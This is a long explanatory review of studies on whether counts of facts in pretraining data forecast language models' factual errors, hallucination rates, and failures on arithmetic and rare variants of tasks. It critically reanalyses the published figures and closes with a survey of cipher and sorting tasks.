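Specificity improves the group-level fit, most of all for rare facts, whose co-occurrence counts are too similar to tell them apart. Among the fifth of facts with the lowest counts, the R-squared for Pythia-12B is 0.047 with co-occurrence alone and 0.757 with SMI.

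Including model size barely improves the fit. SMI's R-squared is on average only 0.003 to 0.004 higher than MI's, although Jiang and colleagues point out that SMI does better for all 24 models and that the difference is statistically significant. The gain doesn't show that the formula captures the effect of size. Each line is fitted to the facts for one model, so size is the same for every point and can't help to tell the points apart. The size term only bends the scale slightly, which happens to bring the points a little closer to a straight line.

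Comparing models would be a better test, but the formula gives them nearly the same scores. For a fact with an MI of 0.5, going from 14 million parameters to 176 billion raises SMI only from 0.486 to 0.491. The researchers' results show that accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, so the separate line for each model has to account for nearly all of that rise.

### A good fit is not yet a forecast

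Jiang and colleagues fitted each line to the answers of an already trained model, and they report no test on models or facts left out of the fit. Their R-squared values therefore measure how well each line describes the data it was fitted to. To forecast a new model's accuracy, a developer would have to use an existing model's line and assume that it still applies.

The models' lines differ enough to matter. At the maximum SMI of 1, accuracy is about 53% for BLOOM-176B, 58% for GPT-NeoX-20B, 59% for Pythia-12B and 63% for the researchers' own 13-billion-parameter model. BLOOM's line would therefore underestimate the last model's accuracy on the best-covered facts by about ten percentage points. Adjusting for size would not fix the error, because BLOOM is the largest model but has the lowest accuracy at this SMI.

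Smith and colleagues fitted a single equation to the academic references written by all 16 of their models. Its inputs are the model's size and the number of scholarly works on the topic. R-squared was 0.60 across 384 combinations of model and topic. This is lower than SMI's figures for large models, but the task is harder, and the result is more relevant to forecasting because the same equation has to work for every model.

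A forecaster may also care about only one type of fact. In the earlier version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues report that R-squared for their 13-billion-parameter model was lower within each type of fact than across all 15, and that it varied considerably between types. They suggest the reason is that there were too few facts of each type. Alternatively, some types may have both higher scores and easier answers, which would improve the overall fit without helping anyone predict, for example, which birthplaces a model knows.

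### Is there a ceiling on what models can learn?

Jiang and colleagues infer from the accuracies of 53% to 63% that pretraining alone has an inherent limit, beyond which models will need retrieval or other help. Much of this apparent limit is probably due to their test, which averages accuracy over all 20 phrasings, including several odd ones such as "cradle was in" for a person's birthplace. Their 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the birthplace questions ranged from 18.6% to 28.2% depending on the phrasing.

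The estimated ceiling also changed between versions of the paper, from about 80% in 2025 to between 53% and 63% in 2026. It applies only to averages, and Pythia-12B scored at least 80% on 745 individual facts. The figures are stronger evidence of diminishing returns from more mentions, for these models on this test, than of a limit on accuracy for models in general.

### Errors on single facts

For Pythia-12B, the squared error per fact is 0.075, which has a square root of 0.27, so the line typically misses a fact's accuracy by about 27 percentage points. That is a large error because the model scores below 20% on about three-quarters of the facts.

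For some models, predicting the same accuracy for every fact could be more accurate than using SMI to forecast from the corpus. The researchers give the number of facts in each 20-point band of accuracy, and Pythia-410M scored below 20% on 88% of the facts. Always forecasting this model's average accuracy would give a squared error of at most 0.059, however the accuracies are spread within each band. SMI's squared error is 0.070, yet its R-squared for the same model is 0.705.

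For Pythia-12B, the bands are too wide to show whether the constant forecast has a lower error than SMI. Its error could be as high as 0.087, which is worse than SMI's, but it is about 0.05, which is better, if the facts are spread evenly within each band.

SMI may still carry information about single facts. A line fitted directly to the facts could not do worse than a constant on those same facts. But the researchers fitted their line to the bins and apparently gave each bin equal weight, so a bin with a handful of facts would have influenced the line as much as one with hundreds. For Pythia-14M, replacing the co-occurrence score with SMI improves R-squared but increases the error per fact.

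Part of the error may come from the test questions. Pythia-14M, which is far too small to have learned much, scored at least 80% on 598 facts, between 20% and 80% on seven, and below 20% on the other 11,924. The next three Pythia models also scored at least 80% on exactly 598 facts. A model could probably get these facts right without having learned them, for example because the answer is part of the entity's name, so counts of mentions would not predict these successes.

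### Four facts that the counts get wrong

Jiang and colleagues describe four facts for which the co-occurrence count is badly misleading. Two involve the Hungarian sports club Csepel SC and the Estonian singer Liis Lemsalu. Both rarely appear in the corpus, but the model usually gave the right answers. The other two involve Ohio and Paris, which appear with the expected answers more than a million times, but the model usually failed.

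The researchers use these cases to argue for specificity, but don't show the MI of each fact. It can be calculated from their counts and the corpus size of 2.3 billion paragraphs, which Jiang and colleagues give in the earlier version:

| Entity and expected answer | Paragraphs with the entity | Paragraphs with the answer | Paragraphs with both | Times more often than chance | log₂ *I* | Accuracy |
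|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Csepel SC, Budapest | 398 | 748,860 | 172 | 1,327 | −20.3 | 65.5% |
| Liis Lemsalu, Estonia | 307 | 967,207 | 160 | 1,239 | −20.4 | 57.0% |
| Ohio, Columbus | 11,894,303 | 3,718,483 | 1,210,957 | 63 | −8.3 | 19.3% |
| Paris, Europe | 20,902,571 | 59,408,155 | 3,761,610 | 7 | −7.8 | 4.3% |

The formula doesn't correct the forecasts. A higher log₂ *I* means a higher MI, so Paris still has the highest MI, although the model did worst on it. SMI gives the same ranking, because raising every MI to the same power doesn't change the order. The exact corpus size hardly matters either, since Paris would rank above Csepel SC in any corpus of more than about 330 million paragraphs.

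MI fails here because the pairs differ far more in frequency than in specificity. Paris and Europe appear together about 22,000 times as often as Csepel SC and Budapest. The logarithm that measures specificity is less than four times as large for Csepel SC (10.4) as for Paris (2.8), so *I* is still about 5,900 times as large for Paris.

The logarithm alone would rank all four facts correctly, but it would be a bad general forecast. It is highest for two names that each appear only once in the corpus, in the same paragraph, so a forecaster who used it would expect models to do best on some of the facts they saw only once.

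Budapest is in 43% of the paragraphs about Csepel SC, and Estonia is in 52% of those about Liis Lemsalu. Jiang and colleagues explain the two successes by saying that the answer almost always appears when the entity does, which overstates these shares. The shares are still well above the 18% for Paris and Europe and the 10% for Ohio and Columbus.

The failure on Paris is also weak evidence about what the model has learned. The researchers note that a model is likely to complete "Paris is located in" with "France". That is true, but the marking rule counts it as wrong unless the completion also mentions Europe. The count was a good guide to whether the fact was in the model's training data, but not to which of two competing answers the model would give.

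### Why accuracy on groups doesn't carry over

How much a group-level forecast reveals about single answers depends on how steeply accuracy rises with the count. In this invented example, two models each answer 100 questions in each of five groups:

| Documents naming both entities | Model A's accuracy | Model B's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 10 | 40% | 30% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 70% |
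| 10,000 | 70% | 90% |

Both models' accuracies lie exactly on a straight line, so R-squared for the groups is 1 in both cases. The forecasts for single questions are much less accurate, and they differ between the models:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| R-squared for groups | 1 | 1 |
| R-squared for single questions | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Right-or-wrong forecasts that come true | 62% | 74% |

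R-squared for groups measures how closely the averages follow a line, but not how steep the line is. A forecaster who always predicts a correct answer is right 90% of the time in Model B's top group, compared with 70% in Model A's. Real models can be closer to Model A, as BLOOM-176B was on trivia questions.

AUROC also depends on how the questions are spread across the groups. Suppose Model A's 500 questions were mostly in the middle, with 20, 130, 200, 130 and 20 questions in the five groups. Each group's accuracy would stay the same, so R-squared for the groups would still be 1. But AUROC would fall to 0.60, because more pairs of questions would have the same count or nearly the same chance of success. Jiang and colleagues' facts are also concentrated in the middle, with most pairs of entities appearing together between ten and 1,000 times.

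To improve item-level forecasts, a forecaster needs something that separates questions with the same count. Measuring the same count more precisely won't be enough.

### Forecasting single answers from their wording

Zhang and colleagues tried to predict individual errors by counting how often the exact wording of each question and answer appears in the RedPajama corpus. They tested models with three billion and seven billion parameters. Their method also works for questions that aren't centered on named entities, such as who said a famous line.

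They split each question into overlapping sequences of one to five tokens, called n-grams, and averaged the n-grams' counts. They also had GPT-4o pick out key phrases, and computed a second score for how often each n-gram's last token follows the tokens before it. They did much the same for the answers, using shorter n-grams. For comparison, they averaged the log-probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer, a simple measure of its confidence.

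Log-probability was the best single predictor on all three question sets. Counts of the question's wording had an AUROC of about 0.6 on TriviaQA and on NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions for models that answer without a passage. On CoQA, where the model copies its answer from a given passage, these counts had no measurable relation to accuracy. The frequency of the copied answer predicted accuracy there, but less well under a more lenient marking rule.

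An average of such counts is a crude measure. One of their example questions is which two authors were responsible for the *Communist Manifesto*, published on 21 February 1848. "Manifesto" appears about 1.6 million times in the parts of the corpus they searched, while "21, 1848" appears about 4,600 times. The first count affects the average far more than the second, even though the second phrase is much more specific to the question.

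Longer sequences are more specific, but many have a count of zero, including 21% of the four-token sequences and 44% of the five-token sequences in NQ-Open. Some of these are ordinary phrases, such as "asked king to send him".

### Do counts add anything to confidence?

Zhang and colleagues then combined the counts with log-probability by training small decision trees to separate right answers from wrong ones. These trees sort answers by a series of yes-or-no thresholds. Half of the answers in each test were wrong, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows the results for the larger model, using trees with up to three thresholds in a row. The ranges are standard deviations over five runs.

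| Questions | Log-probability alone | With corpus counts |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3% ± 2.6 | 78.1% ± 2.6 |
| NQ-Open | 58.8% ± 7.6 | 72.7% ± 5.7 |
| CoQA | 71.2% ± 1.2 | 72.8% ± 1.0 |

The gains on TriviaQA and CoQA are small. The gain on NQ-Open is larger, but a single cut-off on log-probability scored 64.2% there, with a standard deviation of 12.6 points. The tree with counts beat that simpler method by 8.5 points, which is less than the standard deviation. When the researchers replaced the average counts with their second score, the same kind of tree scored only 55.2%.

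These figures are noisy because the tests were tiny. All the NQ-Open accuracies are multiples of 1/165, so each of the five runs probably tested only 33 answers. The spread was smaller when the researchers marked an answer as correct if it overlapped enough with an accepted one. Under this rule, counts raised the tree's accuracy from 50.1% to 61.0%, with standard deviations of about four points. So the counts probably help on NQ-Open, where log-probability alone was no better than guessing. But the forecasts were still wrong 39% of the time, which makes them not much use for deciding whether to trust an answer.

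### Why very common answers were often wrong

Zhang and colleagues found that, among less common answers, those that appeared more often in the corpus were more often correct, but the most common answers were often wrong.

Many of these weren't answers. The researchers had shown the model example questions and answers marked "Q:" and "A:", and it sometimes wrote "Q:" instead of an answer. "Q:" is very common in web text, so it has a high count. In one NQ-Open tree, a single branch caught 57 wrong answers, and all the examples the researchers show from it consist of "Q:". If the dataset was as small as the accuracies suggest, it had only about 82 wrong answers, so this branch caught most of them. A filter that looks for "Q:" could also detect these failures, without using counts.

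A model's wrong answer can also be a real and common name. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it. For ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), about 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the correct answers, depending on the subject.

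The pattern was strongest for basketball players, whose birthplaces ChatGPT got right least often. The median wrong city was in 186 language editions, and the median right one was in 75. ChatGPT also repeated the same few cities so often that only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct. Films showed the reverse, with the median wrong director in five editions and the median right one in 21. A popular answer is therefore more likely to be wrong for some kinds of question but not for others.

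Models can be just as confident in answers that are much less likely to be right. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), models were right 45% of the time when they chose one of the least popular options in a multiple-choice question, but only 3% of the time when they chose one of the most popular. Their confidence stayed between 54% and 59%. When the right option was "None of the above", they chose it 11% of the time and chose the most popular name 34% of the time.

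### Counting the question and the answer together

For a single answer, the most helpful count may be how often the question's entity appears with the model's answer. A forecaster can look this up without knowing the right answer. Ni and colleagues counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the entity and the model's answer. For films, the median was 9 articles when ChatGPT was right and 2 when it was wrong. The medians were 17 and 4.5 for songs, and 3 and 1 for basketball players.

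This signal is more specific than the answer's popularity, but it isn't independent of the model's confidence. For films and songs, models were more confident in wrong answers that often appeared with the question's entity. So when a model names a film's producer instead of its director, both its confidence and the count may be high.

Ni and colleagues still found that combining the model's own confidence with these counts and the popularity measures made the confidence scores more realistic. Across six models and three datasets, average confidence in wrong answers fell from 76.5% to 25.4%, and the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 35.6 percentage points to 5.0. Scaling down every confidence score would have closed some of this gap without the counts. A separate measure of how well confidence agreed with correctness improved less, from 77.1% to 83.7%.

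Counts may add less when a model is better at judging its own answers. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model stated their confidence along with their answers to trivia questions. On 99 questions each, the stated confidence predicted which answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet, far above the 0.6 that Zhang and colleagues got from question counts with a much weaker model. DeepSeek made only about nine mistakes, so its figure is uncertain. But if a model's stated confidence is this informative, corpus counts can improve on it only by helping to identify the few mistakes the model makes with high confidence.

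## Do the forecasts hold for the strongest models, whose training data are secret?

Strong models still fail more often on obscure facts than on well-known ones, even though they have usually stored both. Because developers keep the training data secret, outsiders can't count how often each fact appears in it and have to use substitutes, such as how many people visit a Wikipedia page.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. The models ranged from Gemma 3 1B, which is small enough for a phone, to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which now have successors. The paper examined whether a model gives a wrong answer because it never stored the fact (an empty shelf) or because it can't find it (a lost key).

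### Storing a fact and recalling it

To test whether a model had encoded a fact, meaning stored it, the researchers showed the model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears. According to one article, three former members of the group Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The model saw everything up to the word "bassist" and had to continue the text. In another version, a question replaced the unfinished sentence. The model made eight attempts at each version, and the fact counted as encoded if most attempts at either version were right.

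To test recall, the researchers took the article away and asked four questions. Two asked for the bassist, in different words, and two asked for the band that Paterson helped to form. A model recalled the fact only if it answered all four correctly more than half the time. The researchers also repeated these questions with extended reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The results for five of the models, as shares of all the facts, were:

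| Model | Encoded | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled only with reasoning | Encoded but never recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 17.9% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and fewer than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model recall facts it has already encoded.

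Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the scoring, because a model has to pass only one of two tests to show encoding but all four to show recall. A model with a 92% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, would appear to encode 99% of the facts but recall only 72%, even if recalling a fact were no harder than storing it. Those figures are close to Gemini 3 Pro's result. In practice, a model that fails one question about a fact will often fail the others, so the scoring explains less of the gap than this example suggests. When the researchers considered only the two questions that asked for the answer in the article's order, GPT-5 still failed on 17% of the facts it had encoded.

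The article's text may also help a model work out an answer it has not memorised. The researchers tried to prevent this by choosing facts that are hard to guess, but could not rule it out.

### Why rare facts still cause more errors

The researchers compared facts from the least visited fifth of the pages with facts from the most visited fifth. The results for Gemini 3 Pro were:

| Measure | Least visited pages | Most visited pages | Gap (points) |
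|---|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% | 5.0 |
| Encoded facts recalled without reasoning | 63.3% | 84.6% | 21.3 |
| Encoded facts recalled with or without reasoning | 83.4% | 95.9% | 12.5 |

In other leading models, the gap in recall without reasoning was often more than 25 points. Combining the first two rows shows that Gemini 3 Pro directly recalled about 60% of all facts from the least visited pages and 84% of those from the most visited. If the two groups had differed only in encoding, the gap would have been about four points instead of 24.

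This changes the explanation of why rarity leads to errors. A small model can lose what it gained from one mention of a rare fact before the next mention, so it never learns the fact. The strongest models have learned most of the rare facts in this test, but need more help to produce them. The researchers suggest that recall depends on how closely a question resembles the training text that contained the fact. A common fact appears in many contexts, so a question is more likely to resemble one of them.

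A low count can therefore warn of a wrong answer, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the fact. More parameters may not help much with recall. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of facts that were missing fell from 85% to 23%, but the share that were encoded but never recalled rose from 13% to 32%.

A forecast also needs to specify whether the model will reason before answering. Reasoning reduces the number of failures, but it can make rarity a stronger predictor of those that remain. Without reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall encoded facts 2.4 times as often when they came from the least visited pages. When reasoning was available, that ratio rose to four.

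Some recall failures don't depend on how many documents contain a fact. The musician Bobby Paterson and the band Love and Money appear together in the same number of documents whether a question asks for the musician or the band. Yet GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the questions followed the order of the article and 74% when they reversed it. With multiple-choice questions, the reversed order was easier for nine of the 13 models and about as hard for the other four, so the models could recognise the answer to a reversed question better than they could produce it.

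These results apply only to facts in Wikipedia, which developers probably favour when they choose training text. Even its least visited pages may be better represented in the training data than a local newspaper or a company's manual. The researchers also discarded questions for which a web search found several possible answers, which may have removed some of the more obscure facts. Even the best models did badly on the hardest of Li's questions, so they still get many obscure facts wrong.

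### Two studies that found little or no relation

Some studies of recent models have found almost no connection between frequency and errors. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked three models to assign SNOMED CT codes to phrases in hospital discharge summaries. SNOMED CT is a catalogue that gives every disease, symptom and procedure its own number. A code counted as a hallucination if it was not in the catalogue's current US edition.

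The models invented codes slightly more often for rarer medical concepts, but the correlation was only −0.039, so a concept's frequency accounted for about 0.15% of the variation. The frequency of the exact phrase in the summaries had no significant relation to invented codes.

The frequencies are a poor substitute for training counts. Born and colleagues estimated them by running a commercial program over 100,000 discharge summaries. These summaries show how often doctors write about a heart attack, for example, but not how often its code appears online. A model can learn the code only from text that shows it next to the name, such as an online coding table. Born and colleagues also appear to have used raw frequencies, although the logarithms of frequencies predicted accuracy far better in Jiang and colleagues' study.

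Invented codes were also only a minority of the errors:

| Model | Correct code | Real but wrong code | Code not in the edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 56% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39% | 42% | 19% |

The correlation excludes the middle column of errors, so it does not show whether models give the wrong code more often for rare concepts. Some codes in the last column are outdated or belong to another country's edition, so a model may have learned them from real documents. The study is good evidence that how often a disease appears in hospital notes does not predict invented codes, but it is weak evidence about whether counts from training data do.

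In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) had access to real training counts for one of their models, the open Olmo 3 7B Think. They gave it 100 texts, mostly Wikipedia introductions on famous topics, with 12 questions about each. They then replaced the names, numbers and dates with invented ones and asked the same questions. The model's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.6%, although every text still contained the information needed to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so even a strong model answers more accurately when the material is familiar.

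If a text is familiar because its names are frequent, accuracy should fall most when the original names are common. Tighidet and colleagues used infini-gram to count the names in Olmo 3's training data and found no clear relation (correlation −0.10, 95% confidence interval −0.25 to 0.03). This is fairly strong evidence against the predicted relation for this measure, because the interval excludes all but tiny positive correlations.

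But the study measured how much worse a model reads when a text becomes unfamiliar, not whether it can recall a fact. All the topics were famous, so there were few rare names to compare with common ones. The study also averaged the counts in each text before taking the logarithm, so one very common name, such as a country's, could outweigh all the others. Names may not have mattered much for this model anyway. On questions whose answers stayed the same, replacing only the names lowered its accuracy by 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

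### Predicting ignorance is not predicting false answers

A model that doesn't know an answer can guess or abstain. Counts may help predict what it doesn't know, but post-training strongly affects what it does next. The share of questions that receive a false answer is roughly:

false answers = share of questions the model cannot answer correctly × share of those on which it guesses

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that measures these two factors separately. Its questions cover subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The "hallucination rate" is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving a partly correct one.

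Current models differ widely in how often they guess. In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, which appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67. That implies that it answers 12% of all questions wrongly, or about 57% of those it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon, at medium reasoning effort, and Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%.

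Whatever their accuracy, these two Gemini models give false answers to at most about 4% of the questions, so Fable 5.2 gives at least about three times as many, although it knows more. The next-lowest rate is 8%, from LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, so a model doesn't need to know much to avoid guessing.

A developer can change how often a model guesses without much changing what it knows. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September, before the new version of the test, that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by only four points. If accuracy rose from 50% to 54% on 1,000 questions, the older model would give false answers to 460 of the 500 questions it didn't get right, and the newer one to about 235 of 460. At the old hallucination rate, the newer model would still give 423 false answers, so less guessing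 accounts for most of the improvement.

Guessing may also depend on the count itself. If post-training has taught a model to abstain when a name is unfamiliar, false answers could be most common for facts of middling frequency, as in this invented example:

| Documents naming both entities | Not answered correctly | Guesses among those | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 40% | 50% | 20% |
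| 100,000 | 10% | 90% | 9% |

The count perfectly predicts which groups the model knows least about, but the group with the most false answers has a middling count. Forecasting false answers would require measuring guessing separately for rare and common facts, because an average hallucination rate for the whole test would not show this pattern.

### Using public counts instead

A proxy corpus can help predict what a model doesn't know only if the same facts tend to be common in the corpus and in the model's secret training data. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents relevant to each of a set of trivia questions in five public collections, and the rank correlations between pairs of collections ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. The lowest correlations involved Wikipedia, which is much smaller than the other collections and contains only one kind of text.

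These correlations suggest that a ranking from one large web corpus will mostly hold for another. But the public collections share sources, including Wikipedia and archived web pages, and a secret corpus may contain much that they do not. Most of the trivia questions also had between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, so the correlations don't show that the ranking would hold for facts with only one, five or 20.

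A proxy corpus also ranks facts by frequency but doesn't give their actual counts in the training data. Scaling up its counts, as Kandpal and colleagues did for GPT-3, can't recover facts that a small corpus misses. Suppose OpenWebText (39 gigabytes) were a random sample of a corpus the size of the Pile (825 gigabytes). A fact in ten of the larger corpus's documents would have about a 62% chance of being absent from the sample, which would make its scaled count zero. If it appeared once, its scaled count would be 21 instead of ten.

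Even so, counts from public text can be informative about models trained on other text, as they were in Pan and colleagues' study of questions with conflicting answers.

Page views are easier to obtain, because Wikipedia publishes them, but they measure readers' interest rather than the amount of text. A death or a new film can send millions of people to a page without changing a finished model's training data. An article also has only one view count, however many facts it contains. Page views predicted accuracy less well than co-occurrence counts in Gottesman and colleagues' tests, and Mozafari and colleagues found that they hardly reflect how often the rarest entities are mentioned in training data. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* calls page views an imperfect proxy and predicts that real counts would show an even larger difference between popular and rare facts.

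### Estimating frequency from inside a model

Some developers release a model's weights but not its training data. Researchers may still be able to estimate how often the data mentioned something by examining how the model represents it. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* tests this on relations such as which instrument a musician plays.

Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model turns the name into a list of numbers and, after many further calculations, produces "trumpet". The researchers replaced most of those calculations with a linear formula, which multiplies the list by a fixed table of numbers and adds a constant. They fitted the formula to eight examples and tested it on others. They also tested whether they could use it to change the list for Miles Davis so that the model would name another instrument, such as the guitar.

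The formula worked better for relations whose entities often appear together. Across relations, the co-occurrence count correlated with success at editing at 0.82. For OLMo-7B, editing became almost perfectly reliable once the pairs in a relation appeared together about 1,000 times on average in the training data. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B.

The researchers then reversed the inference by training a program to estimate how often a name appears in a model's training data from how well the formula works for that name. To imitate a model with secret data, they trained the program on OLMo-7B and tested it on GPT-J, and vice versa. The table gives the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true count for this method and two simpler ones.

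| Count estimated | Model tested | From the linear formula | From the model's answers and their probabilities | Always the average count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Answer alone | OLMo-7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Both entities together | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Both entities together | OLMo-7B | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The method gives rough estimates for single names, though it did much better on GPT-J than on OLMo-7B. It is less useful for co-occurrence counts, which predict accuracy better. The researchers describe the co-occurrence estimates as barely better than always giving the average, and the differences are uncertain because results varied considerably between runs.

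Individual estimates can be far off. The program estimated that GPT-J's training data mentioned Princess Diana 5,826 times when it used the question about Prince William's mother, but 131 times when it used the same question about Prince Harry. The true count was 27,094. It also estimated 974,550 mentions of the constellation Boötes, when the true count was 2,817.

Outsiders can't use this method on GPT-6 or Claude, because it requires access to a model's weights. The researchers also adjusted their estimates for the total amount of text each model had trained on, a figure many developers don't disclose. Even with access, the method is a roundabout way to forecast errors, because someone who has the model and a list of questions with known answers can just ask it the questions. The estimates are more useful for investigating what a model's training data contained, such as whether it included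 much computer code.

### What the substitutes miss

A public corpus leaves out text that a developer has licensed, such as books, news archives or medical journals. A fact that is rare on the open web may be common in these sources, so public counts would underestimate what the model knows. They can also overestimate it if the developer filtered out web pages that contain the fact, or removed duplicates that the public corpus keeps.

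Model-generated text can change the counts even more. A developer could turn one document about an obscure drug into hundreds of paraphrases and practice questions. The web would still contain one document, but the model would have been trained on the same facts hundreds of times. Chang and colleagues found that models forget facts more slowly when they are trained on paraphrases rather than exact copies. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* mentions training on self-generated questions and answers as a possible way to improve recall. If developers generate text mainly about obscure subjects, public counts will become less predictive of accuracy on those subjects, where forecasters need them most.

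Post-training data is unavailable too. It affects whether a model reasons, guesses or abstains, so two models with the same pretraining corpus could have very different error rates.

A forecaster can test whether a proxy works for a particular model with a few hundred questions that have known answers, grouped by their public counts. For each group, the forecaster measures how often the model is right, wrong or abstains, using the same reasoning setting that users will have. With 100 questions in a group and an accuracy of 50%, the margin of error is about ten points in either direction. That is small enough to detect a gap like the 24 points between Gemini 3 Pro's results on the least and most visited pages.

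Testing each subject separately also helps. If a model does much better on rare legal facts than on equally rare medical ones, its developer may have added legal text that the public corpus lacks, and a single curve for both subjects would be misleading. The forecaster has to repeat the test when the developer releases a new version, because the guessing rate can change greatly while the public counts stay the same.

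## Do counts also forecast errors in arithmetic, unusual tasks, images and citations?

Researchers have linked training-data counts to errors in arithmetic, image recognition and unusual versions of familiar tasks. Some effects were very large in older models, but newer models solve many of the same problems almost perfectly, which leaves few errors to predict. There is less evidence that counts can predict which references will be invented or which medical diagnoses will be wrong.

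### Arithmetic

A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well on 23 × 18 as on 24 × 18, however often 23 and 24 appear in text. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on three open models with up to six billion parameters. They counted how often each number appears in the Pile, the models' training corpus, then asked the models to add or multiply pairs of numbers, the first below 100 and the second between 1 and 50. They measured the effect of frequency as accuracy on the most common tenth of the first numbers minus accuracy on the least common tenth.

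The largest model, GPT-J, was given two solved examples before each question. It got 36% of the multiplications right, and its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the most common numbers than on the least common. For addition, it got 88% right and the gap was 17 points. Its accuracy at multiplying 24 was more than 20 points higher than at multiplying 23. Even the less common numbers appear millions of times in the Pile, the model's training data.

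Part of the gap probably arises because some problems are easier than others. The test used 100 first numbers, so each tenth contained only ten, and the most common ten probably include 1, 2 and 10, which are easy to multiply by. Difficulty is a weaker explanation for the difference between 23 and 24, which are almost the same size. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, but they found that the multiplication gap grew to 90 points when they counted how often the first number appears near the correct answer in the training data. This suggests the model had memorised some products.

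The accuracy gap between common and rare numbers can be large only if a model makes many mistakes. With 16 solved examples, GPT-J converted years to months correctly 57% of the time, and the gap was 59 points. It made no errors converting decades to years, which only requires appending a zero, so there was no gap. If a model answers 99% of questions correctly, the gap can't exceed ten points, even if every error involves the rarest tenth of the numbers. Today's leading models rarely fail at two-digit multiplication, so these counts are no longer a useful forecast for it. Testing whether frequency still matters would require harder problems.

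### Rare versions of familiar tasks

A count can also measure how common a whole task is. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared tasks common in web text with rarer ones of about equal complexity. One task was decoding shift ciphers, which replace every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of one turns "cat" into "dbu".

In the web corpus C4, the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. A shift of one is the simplest to explain, Julius Caesar used a shift of three, and people on internet forums use 13. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of one, 76% with a shift of three and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded fewer than 3% with any of the other 22 shifts. The researchers found similar differences in other tasks:

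| Common task | GPT-4's accuracy | Rare task | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of one | 82% | Decode a shift of two | 2% |
| Join the first letters of several words | 76% | Join their second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse | 32% |

Sorting helps check whether reversing an order is simply harder. C4 mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. It mentions ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well both ways (82% and 80%).

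Smaller differences in frequency also seemed to matter. In Pig Latin, a children's word game, "pig" becomes "igpay". Variants of the game add different endings to words that begin with a vowel. McCoy and colleagues counted examples of four variants in the Pile and found 68 of the most common and eight of the rarest. GPT-4's accuracy at writing these variants rose with their frequency, from 23% to 42%.

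The counts did not fully predict GPT-4's performance. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's undisclosed training data may contain a different mix of documents. Tasks are also harder to count than names, because someone has to decide which passages are examples of the task.

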